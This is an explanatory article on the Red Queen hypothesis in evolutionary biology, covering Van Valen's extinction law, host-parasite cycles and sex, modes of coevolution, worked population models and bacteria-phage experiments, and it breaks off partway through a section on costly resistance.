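# Red Queen coevolution as a model of perpetual security contests

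## What does the Red Queen hypothesis say?

The Red Queen hypothesis in evolutionary biology holds that a species must keep evolving just to survive, because its enemies keep evolving too, and that all this change gives it no lasting advantage over them. Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, proposed it in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. Other biologists later used it to explain why so many species reproduce sexually. Writers on computer security have applied it to the contests between spammers and spam filters and between malware authors and antivirus makers.

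The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871). Alice runs as fast as she can beside the Red Queen and finds that they have not moved. She objects that in her own country, so much running would generally take you somewhere. The Queen replies that here "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

*Coevolution* occurs when two populations each evolve in response to changes in the other. For example, a weevil evolves a longer snout to bore into a camellia's fruit, and the camellia evolves a thicker rind. *Fitness* is reproductive success, which biologists usually measure as the number of surviving offspring an organism can expect to leave. The hypothesis concerns relative fitness, or how well a species does compared with its rivals and enemies.

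### Van Valen's law and his explanation

Van Valen presented both the fossil pattern and his explanation for it in "A New Evolutionary Law", which, according to the University of Oslo, was the first article in a journal he had founded. Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth (2017) write in *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* that he had wanted to show that groups of species become more likely to die out as they age, but found that they do not.

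His data recorded how long some 25,000 groups (genera, families and the like) lasted in the fossil record. One of his cases, which appears in the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, an online textbook chapter, is the brachiopods, shelled sea animals that look rather like clams. Of their extinct families, 180 lasted at least 10 million years and only four lasted more than 250 million. When Van Valen plotted such counts on a logarithmic scale, the points fell close to a straight line. A straight line on that scale means that the same fraction of the survivors disappears in every interval of time. If $N_0$ families start out, the number left after a time $t$ is

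$$N(t) = N_0 e^{-\delta t}$$

where $\delta$, the chance of extinction per unit of time, stays the same whatever the value of $t$. The two brachiopod counts, taken alone, imply that about half of the surviving families vanished every 44 million years. A family that had already lasted 200 million years had no better prospects than a new one.

Van Valen called this the law of constant extinction. In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), he restated it as applying only to groups whose members live in ecologically similar ways, and he allowed that the chance of extinction differs between such groups.

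Van Valen proposed an explanation for why old lineages go extinct as readily as young ones, even though natural selection has had longer to improve them. He argued that the energy available to living things is roughly constant, so whatever one species gains, the others between them lose. Game theorists call this kind of contest zero-sum. A species that evolves a better way to catch prey or gather light therefore makes life harder for its neighbours. Some of the neighbours evolve in turn and recover what they lost, at the expense of the species that had improved. Improvements in other species thus keep worsening each species' position, at about the same average pace however long it has existed, and sooner or later it fails to keep up. Its old adaptations give it little protection, because the enemies they worked against have changed.

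In *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy*, Van Valen later measured fitness itself in energy (roughly, what a population can use for growth and reproduction). He thought that counting offspring had serious disadvantages. One advantage of energy is that it can be measured in the same units for every species, whereas a camellia's seeds and a weevil's eggs are hard to compare.

*The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) illustrates change without gain with a simpler example, trees in a forest. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours takes light from them, so selection favours tall trees and the whole forest gets taller. The average tree ends up with as much sunlight as before but has to put more resources into a much bigger trunk, and the resources needed to get the same amount of light can keep increasing.

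The Red Queen hypothesis offered a new explanation of what keeps evolution going. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes the older view, in which species evolve towards the best design for their surroundings, slow down as they near it, and start again only when the surroundings change. Climate and terrain usually change slowly, but a species' enemies can change quickly, and they do so in response to changes in the species itself. Evolution therefore doesn't need a change in climate or terrain to continue.

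### Why paleontologists dispute the law

The law has not held up well. Extinction rates have varied enormously over the history of life, as mass extinctions show most clearly. A group's age also seems to affect its risk of extinction. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, point to the excellent fossil record of planktonic foraminifera (single-celled, shelled organisms that drift in the open sea) over the past 65 million years. Many genera that arose after a mass extinction soon died out, so young genera were at greater risk than established ones, and the risk rose again as groups grew old.

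Vermeij and Roopnarine also dispute the assumption that the resource budget is fixed. Phosphate, a nutrient that limits how much life the ocean can support, has been nearly seven times more concentrated in seawater since the Cretaceous than it was in the early and middle parts of animal history. When resources grow, two enemy species can both do better. Vermeij and Roopnarine also argue that species rarely drive each other extinct outside islands and lakes, because the losers usually survive in some refuge, such as deep water, where their enemies are absent or ineffective.

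The rival account is the *court jester* view, which the paleontologist Anthony Barnosky named. On this view, physical events such as climate shifts, movements of the Earth's crust and occasional asteroid impacts are the main causes of evolutionary change and extinction over long periods. These events are capricious, like a jester, and between them most species change little. The Digital Atlas chapter favours this view and gives lions and hyenas as an example. They have shared parts of Africa, and killed each other, for roughly 3 million years, but neither has changed much in form or displaced the other.

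Žliobaitė and colleagues defend part of the law. Groups in the fossil record typically spread, reach a single peak and then dwindle, which seems inconsistent with random extinction. They examined large mammals in North America, Europe and the Turkana Basin in Africa. They estimated competition from the average number of genera at each fossil site, and environmental conditions from the height of the animals' tooth crowns, which reflects how productive the local vegetation was. The share of genera at their peak correlated with competition at 0.48, 0.86 and 0.87 in the three regions, compared with averages of 0.18 to 0.32 in simulated random histories. The rate of extinction correlated with environmental change at 0.55, 0.63 and 0.65, compared with about 0.1 in the simulations. They infer that competition mostly determines when a group stops expanding, and that the environment mostly drives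 its final extinction. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Turkana data span only six time intervals, and the peaks there correlate even more closely with the environment (0.90) than with competition.

So the law in its original form is probably wrong, or at best true of something other than extinction. That matters little for a contest between two populations. Vermeij and Roopnarine themselves accept that most of the adaptive challenges an organism faces come from other organisms. They fault Van Valen for using a process inside single species to explain a pattern in whole groups over millions of years. Someone who applies the Red Queen to two sides in open conflict needs only the process, which is where the two camps come closest to agreeing.

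### Parasites and the puzzle of sex

Biologists rediscovered the idea in the 1980s, as Brockhurst and his co-authors told the Royal Society, and used it to explain why sexual reproduction is so widespread. In *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis*, written after Van Valen's death, the blogger rpg (2010) called this use "something a bit different" and thought that biologists had largely forgotten or replaced the original conception. The two versions do differ, since Van Valen wrote about many species competing over geological time, while the later version deals with one host and one parasite over a few generations.

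Sexual reproduction is a puzzle because, other things being equal, clones should outbreed the sexual members of a species and replace them. A female who clones herself needs no mate, and all of her offspring can bear young, whereas about half of a sexual female's offspring are typically sons.

Parasites give an advantage to hosts of a rare genetic type, as a simple model shows. Individuals of a species carry different versions of the same gene, called *alleles*, and individuals with the same version (or combination of versions) make up a *type*. Suppose that a host and its parasite each come in two types, green and blue, and that parasites can infect only hosts of their own colour. If 80 per cent of the hosts are green, a green parasite can infect four of every five hosts it meets and a blue parasite only one in five, so green parasites spread. Once 70 per cent of the parasites are green,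 a green host is vulnerable to 70 per cent of the parasites it meets and a blue host to 30 per cent. Blue hosts then leave more offspring and become the common type, and blue parasites spread in their turn.

Biologists call this *negative frequency-dependent selection*: a type does better when it is rare, because its enemies are adapted to the common types. A clone that outbreeds the others becomes common, and the parasites that can infect it multiply. Sexual parents shuffle their genes each generation, so they produce offspring of many rare types, which the current parasites are poorly equipped to infect. Brockhurst and colleagues consider the evidence for this account compelling, and biologists have tested it on animals including freshwater snails and laboratory worms.

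The green and blue model also illustrates a *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. If all the hosts were green, all the parasites would do best as green, and then any host would do better as blue. The only equilibrium is for each side to be half green and half blue. Every host then runs the same risk and every parasite has the same chance of success, whatever its type, so none can improve by switching. Game theorists call an equilibrium *mixed* when a side has to randomise among its moves or, in a population, when several types coexist in fixed proportions.

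The two populations need not ever settle at the half-and-half equilibrium. The parasites adapt to the hosts of a little while ago, overshoot, and cause the hosts to change again. In the standard equations for this game, the two populations circle the equilibrium. Over a full cycle, parasites succeed in half of their encounters, as they would if both populations stayed at the equilibrium.

### Three claims, and three meanings of "stable"

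People who invoke the Red Queen often conflate three claims: that change never stops, that neither side gains on average, and that the same types return in cycles. Each can be true without the others. Neither lions nor hyenas seem to be gaining, although bodily change has more or less stopped. Trees in a rising forest keep changing for a long time with no gain in light, but short trees do not return. The green and blue parasites satisfy all three claims. Two populations can also both change without end while one slowly gains on the other, so that only the first claim holds. Brockhurst and colleagues count three modes of coevolution (fluctuating, escalatory and chase) as forms of the Red Queen, and a regular return of old types characterizes the fluctuating mode in particular.

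Whether the evidence supports the Red Queen hypothesis can depend on which version of it a critic tests. Vermeij and Roopnarine built a simple game in which three species push each other's traits up or down, and went through all 64 possible arrangements of pushes. In only three did all the species keep changing in one direction for ever, so they expect fewer than 5 per cent of such interactions in nature to fit the Red Queen. But the game treats every arrangement as equally likely and every push as equally strong, and there is no reason to expect either in nature. They also count a trait that moves back and forth as stasis, because it has no long-run trend, whereas someone who studies parasites would call some of that movement a Red Queen cycle. If the hypothesis is only that change never stops, 5 per cent is too low even within their own game.

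"Stable" is just as slippery a word, and it can describe three quite different outcomes of a contest.

- A *standstill* is an outcome in which neither side changes any more.
- A *steady score* is an outcome in which both sides keep changing but the rate of successful attack stays about the same. The parasites that succeed in half of their encounters over each circuit have a steady score.
- A *settled win* is an outcome in which one side stays ahead whatever the other does, as when a host evolves a resistance that its parasite never overcomes.

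The Red Queen hypothesis predicts a steady score, in which both sides keep adapting but neither gains. It doesn't fit a standstill, where adaptation stops, or a settled win, where one side gains a lasting advantage. A steady score can look like a settled win, because the number of successful attacks may hardly change for years in either case. But with a steady score, whichever side stops adapting soon loses ground, while after a settled win the winner can stop and still be ahead.

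You can't predict which of these outcomes will occur just from knowing that a contest has a Nash equilibrium. Populations may rest at the equilibrium, which is a standstill, or circle it, which gives a steady score. The equilibrium may also be lopsided, so that one side loses nearly every encounter but cannot do better by changing strategy. An equilibrium also holds only for the strategies considered. If a mutation produces a parasite that can infect both green and blue hosts, an even mix of green and blue no longer protects the hosts.

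## When does coevolution go on forever, and when does it stop?

Whether two enemies keep adapting to each other depends first on what decides an encounter between them. A parasite may have to fit its host as a key fits a lock, while a weevil only needs a snout longer than a fruit's rind is thick. Brockhurst and colleagues use this difference and the number of genes behind a trait to distinguish the fluctuating, escalatory and chase modes of coevolution.

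### How the three modes work

In the *fluctuating* mode, the same few types rise and fall in turn, like the green and blue hosts and parasites. Each side's type depends on a few genes of large effect, and a parasite succeeds only against a host it matches. Hosts of the rarer type do better, and because the parasites respond late, the proportions of types in both populations keep swinging. The cycle needs no new mutations, because the old types survive in small numbers and can return. It stops if one type dies out, or if the swings shrink until the types coexist in fixed proportions.

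In the *escalatory* mode, the only one that is an arms race in the strict sense, both sides grow stronger along one scale. For the weevil and the camellia, the outcome depends on the difference between the length of the snout and the thickness of the rind. Many genes usually contribute to such a trait, each adding a little. When a mutation lengthens the snout, its carriers leave more young until the whole population has it, which biologists call a *selective sweep*. Selection then favours a thicker rind, and the next sweep happens in the camellias.

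An arms race has limits because snouts and rinds take energy to build, and past some length a longer snout harms the weevil more than it helps. The race may then stop, or it may already have driven one species extinct. Brockhurst and colleagues also describe a way for it to continue. If a defence takes a lot of energy to build and no longer stops the strongest attackers, plants that put less energy into it do better. Defences shrink, the attackers' weapons are no longer worth the energy they take, and after a period of decline the race can start again. Biologists have much less evidence for the declining phase than for the rising one.

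In the *chase* mode, the attacker again has to match the defender, but the traits depend on many genes and can vary in many directions at once. Crossbills, for example, are finches that eat pine seeds and need a bill that suits the cones of the local pines, and the form of a cone can change in more than one way. Defenders gain by moving away from the forms that attackers currently fit, and attackers gain by closing the gap. Old forms need not return, so a chase depends on new mutations. Each successful mutation sweeps through its population and leaves it fairly uniform, while populations in different places end up with different forms. A chase should end when one side runs out of new forms. If the defenders run out, the attackers catch them, and if the attackers run out, the defenders escape.

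A pair of species can shift from one mode of coevolution to another. An arms race may give way to fluctuation once further resistance reduces the host's fitness too much, as has happened with bacteria in the laboratory. In theory, each mode can continue indefinitely while both species remain, but no pair lasts forever. The parasite may wipe out its host, the host may evolve to get rid of the parasite, or the host may become too sparse for the parasite to spread.

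### A two-type model, generation by generation

A small calculation shows how the fluctuating mode works. Let $h$ be the share of hosts that belong to type 1, and $p$ the share of parasites that do. The fitness of each type depends on how common its match is on the other side:

$$\text{host 1: } 1-\tfrac12 p \qquad\qquad \text{host 2: } 1-\tfrac12(1-p)$$

$$\text{parasite 1: } 1+h \qquad\qquad \text{parasite 2: } 1+(1-h)$$

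A host that meets only matching parasites therefore leaves half as many offspring as a host that meets none. A parasite that meets only matching hosts leaves twice as many as one that meets none. To get a type's share in the next generation, multiply its present share by its fitness and divide by the average fitness of its population:

$$h' = \frac{h\,(1-\frac12 p)}{h\,(1-\frac12 p)+(1-h)\left(1-\frac12(1-p)\right)} \qquad\quad p' = \frac{p\,(1+h)}{p\,(1+h)+(1-p)(2-h)}$$

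In this example, 60 per cent of the hosts and half of the parasites start as type 1. Because the parasites are evenly split, both host types do equally well and their shares stay the same in the first generation. Type 1 parasites have a fitness of 1.6 against 1.4 for type 2, so their share rises from 0.5 to 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. In the second generation, type 1 hosts are slightly less fit than type 2 hosts (0.733 against 0.767), so their share begins to fall.

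| Generation | Share of hosts in type 1 | Share of parasites in type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.589 | 0.566 |
| 5 | 0.497 | 0.628 |
| 10 | 0.337 | 0.495 |
| 15 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| 20 | 0.752 | 0.497 |
| 31 | 0.142 | 0.471 |
| 43 | 0.940 | 0.533 |
| 58 | 0.020 | 0.355 |

Type 1 parasites overshoot, increasing until generation 5 even though type 1 hosts have already fallen below half by then. Type 1 hosts keep declining until generation 10, and then type 2 goes through the same rise and fall. One cycle is complete after 20 generations, when the parasites are again evenly split and type 1 hosts are again in the majority. The cycle has widened, though, because type 1 now makes up 75 per cent of hosts, compared with 60 per cent at the start.

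The fraction of encounters in which parasites match their hosts, $hp+(1-h)(1-p)$, varies less than the shares $h$ and $p$. Over the first 20 generations it stays between 45 and 53 per cent, averaging just under 50. Over the next 23 it ranges from 27 to 68 per cent but still averages 48. A biologist who sampled the populations only occasionally could easily mistake one of these swings for a lasting gain by one side.

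A little algebra explains why the cycle widens. Write $u$ and $v$ for the distances of $h$ and $p$ from one half. As long as both are small, the equations reduce to

$$u' \approx u-\tfrac13 v \qquad\qquad v' \approx v+\tfrac13 u$$

and squaring and adding gives

$$u'^2+v'^2 \approx \tfrac{10}{9}\,(u^2+v^2)$$

Each generation, the populations' distance from the half-and-half equilibrium thus grows by about 5 per cent and they turn about 18 degrees around it, completing a circuit in 19 or 20 generations. Unless they start exactly at the equilibrium, they spiral away from it.

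How the model treats time makes a great difference to this result. Buckingham and Ashby (2022), in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, reviewed 219 modelling studies and warn that models with separate generations tend to overshoot an equilibrium because they move in jumps. If births and deaths happen continuously, the same differences in fitness give

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=h(1-h)\left(\tfrac12-p\right) \qquad\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(2h-1)$$

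In the continuous-time model, the quantity $h(1-h)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ never changes, so the populations travel round a closed loop. The widening spiral is therefore a reasonable picture of annual plants or insects whose generations do not overlap, but misleading for most other organisms. Adding realism to a continuous-time model often makes the cycles die down.

The game of *matching pennies* has the same structure. Two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. If each player instead drifts towards whichever face has done better lately, play circles the equilibrium without settling on it. The matcher drifts towards heads because the opponent has been playing heads, the opponent then drifts towards tails, and the matcher follows. Programmers see similar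 circling when they train two learning systems against each other.

Play can keep circling a mixed equilibrium because neither side has an incentive to return to it. In matching pennies, if your opponent plays heads half the time, every mixture of heads and tails earns you the same on average, so you lose nothing by drifting away from an even mixture. Your opponent can then gain by changing their mixture too. A person who understands the game can stop circling on her own side by tossing the coin, after which no opponent can exploit her. A population of hosts can't do this deliberately, because its mixture of types depends on which hosts survived.

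### Why rivals settle more easily than enemies

The populations in the model go round because parasites gain from a match and hosts lose by it. If both sides lose by a match, the circling disappears. Imagine two species of bird, each with one type that eats large seeds and another that eats small ones, and suppose that a bird does worse the more birds of the other species share its diet. Give both species the fitness rule that the hosts had. The second equation then changes sign, to $v' \approx v-\tfrac13 u$, and the difference between the species grows:

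$$u'-v' \approx \tfrac43\,(u-v)$$

When two species compete for seeds, a small surplus of large-seed eaters in one favours small-seed eaters in the other, which in turn favours large-seed eaters in the first. Eventually one species eats only large seeds and the other only small ones, and neither would gain by changing. Brockhurst and colleagues expect competition between species to usually end this way, with the rivals diverging, selection weakening, and coevolution gradually stopping.

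In 1984 Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith asked whether a whole community of species that affect one another would evolve without end, even in an unchanging climate, or come to a standstill. Wortel, Peters and Stenseth (2019) report in *Coupled Fast and Slow Feedbacks Lead to Continual Evolution* that the 1984 model allowed both outcomes, depending on how the species interacted, but that Stenseth and Maynard Smith could not translate the conditions into ecological terms.

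Whether coevolution stops can depend on how far each species' improvement sets back its neighbours. Suppose one species improves by one step, which sets its neighbours back by a total of 0.9 steps. They evolve to recover that loss, and in doing so set others back by 0.9 times as much. The successive adjustments are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to ten steps, and evolution practically ceases. If each step instead sets the neighbours back by exactly one step, as in Van Valen's zero-sum contest, the adjustments never end. A small difference in the strength of interactions may therefore separate communities where coevolution stops from those where it continues forever.

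In *Asymmetric ecological conditions favor Red-Queen type of continued evolution over stasis*, Nordbotten and Stenseth (2016) found that whether coevolution continues depends partly on how symmetrically species affect one another. Evolution mostly stops when the effects are symmetric. It may either stop or continue when they are asymmetric, and it is more likely to continue as the asymmetry grows.

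This seems to contradict Brockhurst and colleagues, who write that Red Queen cycles need selection of roughly symmetrical strength on the two sides, but the two groups probably mean different things by symmetry. Brockhurst's group means that both sides must have about equally much at stake. A fox that fails to catch a rabbit loses a meal, while a rabbit that fails to escape loses its life, so selection acts more strongly on rabbits, and the foxes may never respond enough to keep a cycle going. Nordbotten and Stenseth ask whether each species affects the other in the same way. The two seed-eating birds do, and their coevolution stops. A parasite and its host may have equal stakes, but one gains from what the other loses, and their coevolution continues in cycles.

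Asymmetric competition does not guarantee endless change. *Evolution to alternative levels of stable diversity leaves areas of niche space unexplored*, a 2021 simulation study of species that compete asymmetrically on two traits, reports that most randomly chosen settings led to a stable community and only some produced cycles. Dieckmann's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamical Theory of Coevolution* (1997), includes a similar result for competition over body size, worked out with Richard Law and Paul Marrow. Weak asymmetry between species gave a single point of rest. Stronger asymmetry could create several such points or a cycle, and from some starting sizes one species went extinct.

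### Limits on traits need not stop the contest

Physical traits such as snouts cannot grow forever, and some biologists took this as a reason to doubt that Red Queen evolution occurs at all. Michael Rosenzweig and colleagues concluded in 1987 that it depends on boundless traits, for which more is always better, but few real traits are like that.

Dieckmann, Law and Marrow (1995), in *Evolutionary cycling in predator-prey interactions*, found a way for evolution to continue without such traits. Their model follows the numbers and body sizes of a predator and its prey. Without predators, medium-sized prey do best. Predators are best at catching prey of a size that suits their own, so they specialise to some degree. Each birth has a small chance of producing a mutant of slightly different size. A parameter called harvesting efficiency sets how well predators turn killed prey into offspring.

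The model has three possible outcomes. Both body sizes may settle at constant values, and if there are two such resting points, the starting sizes determine which one is reached. The prey may evolve to a size at which the predators can no longer feed themselves and die out. Or both sizes may cycle forever, as the prey evolve away from the size that predators catch best, the predators follow, and the prey turn back before reaching an extreme. Dieckmann and colleagues match these to three outcomes of arms races that Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described in words in 1979: an equilibrium, a victory for one side, and a cycle.

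Cycling requires an intermediate harvesting efficiency. If the predators gain too little from the prey, they remain too scarce to push the prey away from the size it would otherwise have. If they gain a great deal, they can live well without keeping up with the prey's changes. The prey must also evolve fast enough that the predators don't catch up. Dieckmann and colleagues then added chance events and variation in size within each species, and the cycles persisted but became uneven in length. Random variation from large mutations could hide a small cycle.

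This cycle differs from the one in the two-type model, where the two types of host coexist and take turns at being common. Here each new size replaces the old one throughout the population, and mutation has to recreate the old size when the loop comes round again. Without chance events, though, the cycle keeps returning to the same body sizes, just as the two-type model returns to the same shares when births and deaths happen continuously. The predators' average success is therefore the same on every circuit, which makes the outcome a steady score even though every trait stays within bounds. Bonachela, Wortel and Stenseth (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system*, note that biologists first took the Red Queen's perpetual running to mean an unbounded arms race, and now also apply the name to oscillations.

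### Losing a type

Types that become very rare are at risk of dying out by chance. In the two-type model, type 1 hosts fall to 2 per cent by generation 58, which would be four animals in a population of 200. In the equations, a type can recover from any share above zero, which is their least realistic feature.

In *Lotka–Volterra dynamics kills the Red Queen*, Gokhale and colleagues (2013) took the usual model with two host types and two parasite types and let the numbers of hosts and parasites change according to the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard equations for predators and prey. They compared this with a version that reset both populations to their original size after every generation, and ran both versions with and without chance events. Without chance, both oscillated forever. With chance, one of the four types eventually took over its population and the oscillation ended.

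The time until one host type took over depended heavily on whether population sizes could change. When they stayed constant, the expected wait grew exponentially with population size, so a large population could keep cycling for a very long time. When they fluctuated, a takeover came much sooner, and a larger average population delayed it only a little. This is because parasites periodically reduce the hosts to a small number, and a host type that is rare at that moment can easily disappear, whatever the average population. Even a type that began at 5 per cent often took over, because the common type sometimes went through wider swings and died out by chance when its numbers were low.

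The side that loses a type first loses the contest, at least until something new appears. If the hosts lose type 1, every remaining host is of type 2, type 2 parasites can infect all of them, and the parasites have won. If the parasites lose type 1 first, type 1 hosts become immune and spread until the parasites have nothing to infect. Under the conditions Gokhale and colleagues studied, the hosts usually lost a type first. A balanced contest can therefore turn abruptly into a win for one side even though neither side has improved.

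The paper's title claims too much, however. Its authors accept that a series of selective sweeps, in which new types appear and replace old ones, also fits Van Valen's original hypothesis. Their results count against the endless return of the same types, and they conclude that sweeps probably drive most coevolution between hosts and parasites. Their model also has only two types on each side and no way for a lost type to return. They suggest that in nature, migrants may bring lost types back, duplicated genes may supply new ones, and variation at other genes may remain after one gene has become uniform. Having more types may not help much if each still becomes rare in turn. *Red Queen dynamics in multi-host and multi-parasite interaction system* (2015) describes a "winnerless" cycle in which every host and parasite type is the most numerous at some times and rare at others.

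Wortel and colleagues show that a cycle can keep going with only one species evolving when mutation resupplies the lost type. For example, an insect might feed on either of two plants, A and B, and do better when many others of its kind choose the same plant, perhaps because they protect one another or find mates more easily. Plant A gradually builds up defences when insects feed on it, but plant B cannot. When most of the insects feed on A, its defences build up until A is the worse choice, and the population then switches quickly to B. With few insects on it, A drops its defences, and in time the insects switch back.

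Wortel and colleagues proved that this continues forever from almost any starting point if the defences and the mutations are slow compared with the growth of the insect population. The proof does not rely on any particular equation for growth or defence. In one example, a mutation rate of 0.00005 and a feedback rate of 0.0005 gave lasting cycles. Raising these rates to 0.01 and 0.1 made the two types of insect settle at constant numbers, because the defences now responded before the population could overshoot. With no mutation, one type died out. Their examples of slow feedback include flu vaccination, where this season's common viruses become the targets of next season's vaccine.

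### What the modelling literature supports

Most models of coevolution include only some of these conditions, so Buckingham and Ashby caution against drawing general conclusions from any one model. They find that whether a model cycles depends most on its assumptions about how specialised the parasites are and whether population sizes can change.

Specialisation favours cycles. If every parasite can infect only the hosts that it matches, no type is best against all others, and the advantage of being rare is enough to keep changing which types are common. Other models let some parasites infect a wider range of hosts than others do, as happens with many plant diseases. Without some penalty for breadth, both populations would end up as uniform generalists, because a parasite that can infect every host, or a host that can resist every parasite, would always do best. Modellers therefore assume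 a penalty, such as slower growth. Many outcomes are then possible, including coexistence of generalists and specialists in fixed proportions, and slow cycles in which the populations become more general while the benefit of breadth exceeds the penalty and more specialised when the penalty is greater.

The outcome depends on how the cost of resistance rises as well as on its size. If each extra unit of resistance costs more than the one before, hosts tend to settle at a single moderate level. If the cost rises at a nearly constant rate, or a little more slowly as resistance increases, a population is more likely to split into two types that coexist. Biologists can often show that resistance has some cost but have seldom measured how steeply it rises, so they have little basis for predicting which outcome a given pair of species will reach.

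Changing population sizes usually dampen cycles. When resistance to a parasite spreads, fewer parasites survive, so further resistance becomes less valuable and the cycles weaken. In the model of Gokhale and colleagues, changing population sizes also ended cycles, but by making types disappear. The types settle into stable coexistence when numbers adjust smoothly, but if numbers crash, chance removes a type and one side wins. Chance can also sustain cycles that would otherwise die out, by repeatedly knocking populations away from equilibrium.

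The survey also gives some reason to think that theory has exaggerated how common endless cycling is. Of the models Buckingham and Ashby counted, 101 leave out changes in population size and 84 include them, while 108 use discrete time steps and 76 use continuous time. Of the 145 studies that track individual genes, 98 include a version with highly specialised parasites. The more common choice in each case makes cycles more likely. Modellers often made these choices for convenience, or because they were studying the evolution of sex, where cycles were the point of interest. But only 27 of the models include spatial structure, which tends to promote cycling, so not all of the bias is towards cycling.

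The table shows how four conditions affect each of the three stable outcomes. The entries for the standstill and the steady score follow the models described above. Those for the settled win are partly inference, because few of these models give one side a permanent advantage except by extinction.

| Condition | Favours a standstill | Favours a steady score | Favours a settled win |
|---|---|---|---|
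| Costs of attack and defence | Each further improvement costs more than the last, on both sides | An expensive trait stops paying once the enemy has adapted to it, so that giving it up is an advantage | One side can afford its next improvement and the other cannot |
| Limits on traits | Both sides reach a limit or a size that suits them, with no gain from moving | Traits can reverse direction, or can change in so many ways that new forms keep appearing | One side runs out of useful changes first |
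| Specialisation | Specialists and costly generalists coexist in fixed proportions | Each attacker succeeds only against the type that it matches | An attacker appears that defeats every type, or a defender that none can match |
| Extinction and loss of types | Both sides keep their types, and changing population sizes damp the swings | Large populations, mutation or migration prevent the loss of types or replace them | One side dies out, or loses the only type that worked against its enemy |

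## What do experiments and natural records show?

If a parasite gets better at infecting its host and the host gets equally better at resisting, the share of infected hosts hardly changes. A biologist who measured only that share could conclude that neither species had evolved. To detect coevolution, biologists test one species against earlier and later generations of the other.

### How the time-shift test works

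This *time-shift test* needs organisms that survive storage, such as bacteria, some worms, and *phages* (viruses that infect bacteria). Biologists let a host and a parasite live together and freeze samples of both at regular intervals. Later they thaw hosts from one date, such as week 10, expose separate batches to parasites from weeks 1, 10 and 20, and count the infections in each batch. They repeat this with hosts from other dates, then reverse the procedure, keeping the parasites the same and varying the hosts. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that the side kept the same cannot adapt to the other side's improvements, so it no longer offsets them.

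Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, predicted how infection should change under two of the three modes when hosts are exposed to parasites from different times. In an arms race, infection rises steadily from past to present to future parasites, because later parasites have had longer to accumulate improvements. In the fluctuating mode, infection rises and falls as the time gap grows, because the parasites come from times when different types were common.

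They did not cover the chase mode, but how a chase works suggests its pattern. Parasites should do best on hosts from roughly their own time and worse on hosts from long before or long after, with no recovery at longer gaps unless the hosts return to an old form. Most of the studies described here distinguish only between arms races and fluctuation, so some of the reported fluctuation may be a chase.

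Short gaps can also make fluctuation look like an arms race. Gandon and colleagues approximate the cycling of two types on each side with sine waves. Leaving aside the pooling of samples from different generations, their formula for the average infection rate $W$, when the parasites come from $D$ generations after the hosts, is

$$W(D)=\tfrac12+AA'\cos\left(C-\frac{2\pi D}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the length of a cycle, $A$ and $A'$ are the sizes of the swings in the hosts and the parasites, and $C$ is the parasites' lag behind the hosts, expressed as an angle ($2\pi$ for a whole cycle). Suppose that a cycle takes 20 generations and that the parasites peak five generations after the hosts, which is roughly how the two-type model began. With swings of 0.3 on each side, the formula gives these infection rates:

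| Parasites come from | Hosts infected |
|---|---|
| 15 generations earlier | 59% |
| 10 generations earlier | 50% |
| 5 generations earlier | 41% |
| the same time | 50% |
| 5 generations later | 59% |
| 10 generations later | 50% |
| 15 generations later | 41% |

A biologist would need to test a wide range of gaps to tell the modes apart. Testing only gaps of five generations would give 41, 50 and 59 per cent, just as in an arms race. At ten generations there would be no difference, and at 15 the parasites from the future would do worst.

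### Arms races in the test tube

In 2002 Buckling and Rainey grew the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with the phage phi-2 in laboratory culture, regularly transferring a sample to fresh medium. According to Gandon and colleagues, phages from two transfers earlier (about 14 bacterial generations) infected fewer bacteria than contemporary phages did, and phages from two transfers later infected more. A gap that short would not rule out fluctuation, but Buckling and Rainey also tested much longer gaps, and the results still fitted an arms race.

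Earlier experiments had ended much sooner. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* describes studies, mostly of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, in which coevolution lasted between half and one and a half cycles. In a full cycle, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phage then evolves to overcome it. In every case, a resistant bacterium eventually appeared that the phage could not evolve to infect. Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin concluded that bacteria have more room to evolve than phages. Phages attach to particular molecules on the bacterial surface, and bacteria have many possible mutations that alter those molecules, while phages have fewer that restore the fit.

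This asymmetry does not stop every contest involving *E. coli*. In an experiment by Justin Meyer's group, reported in The Microbiologist, the bacterium and its phages went through several rounds of adaptation in only three weeks and formed a complicated network of types.

An attacker in an arms race can keep improving and still fail almost every time. *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* reports another experiment with *P. fluorescens*. The chance that a phage could infect bacteria from the experiment was 0.05 per cent for phages from day 4, 0.4 per cent for those from day 8 and 1.5 per cent for those from day 12, a thirtyfold increase overall.

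### Resistance becomes expensive

The arms race between the bacterium *P. fluorescens* and the phage phi-2 slows down if it runs for long enough. Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, followed the pair and sequenced the phage gene for the tail fibre, which helps the phage infect bacteria. The experiment ran for sixty rounds, according to a 2025 review, *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*. At first, bacteria resisted more and more phages, and phages infected more and more bacteria. Then these gains slowed, while particular types on both sides kept becoming more and less common.

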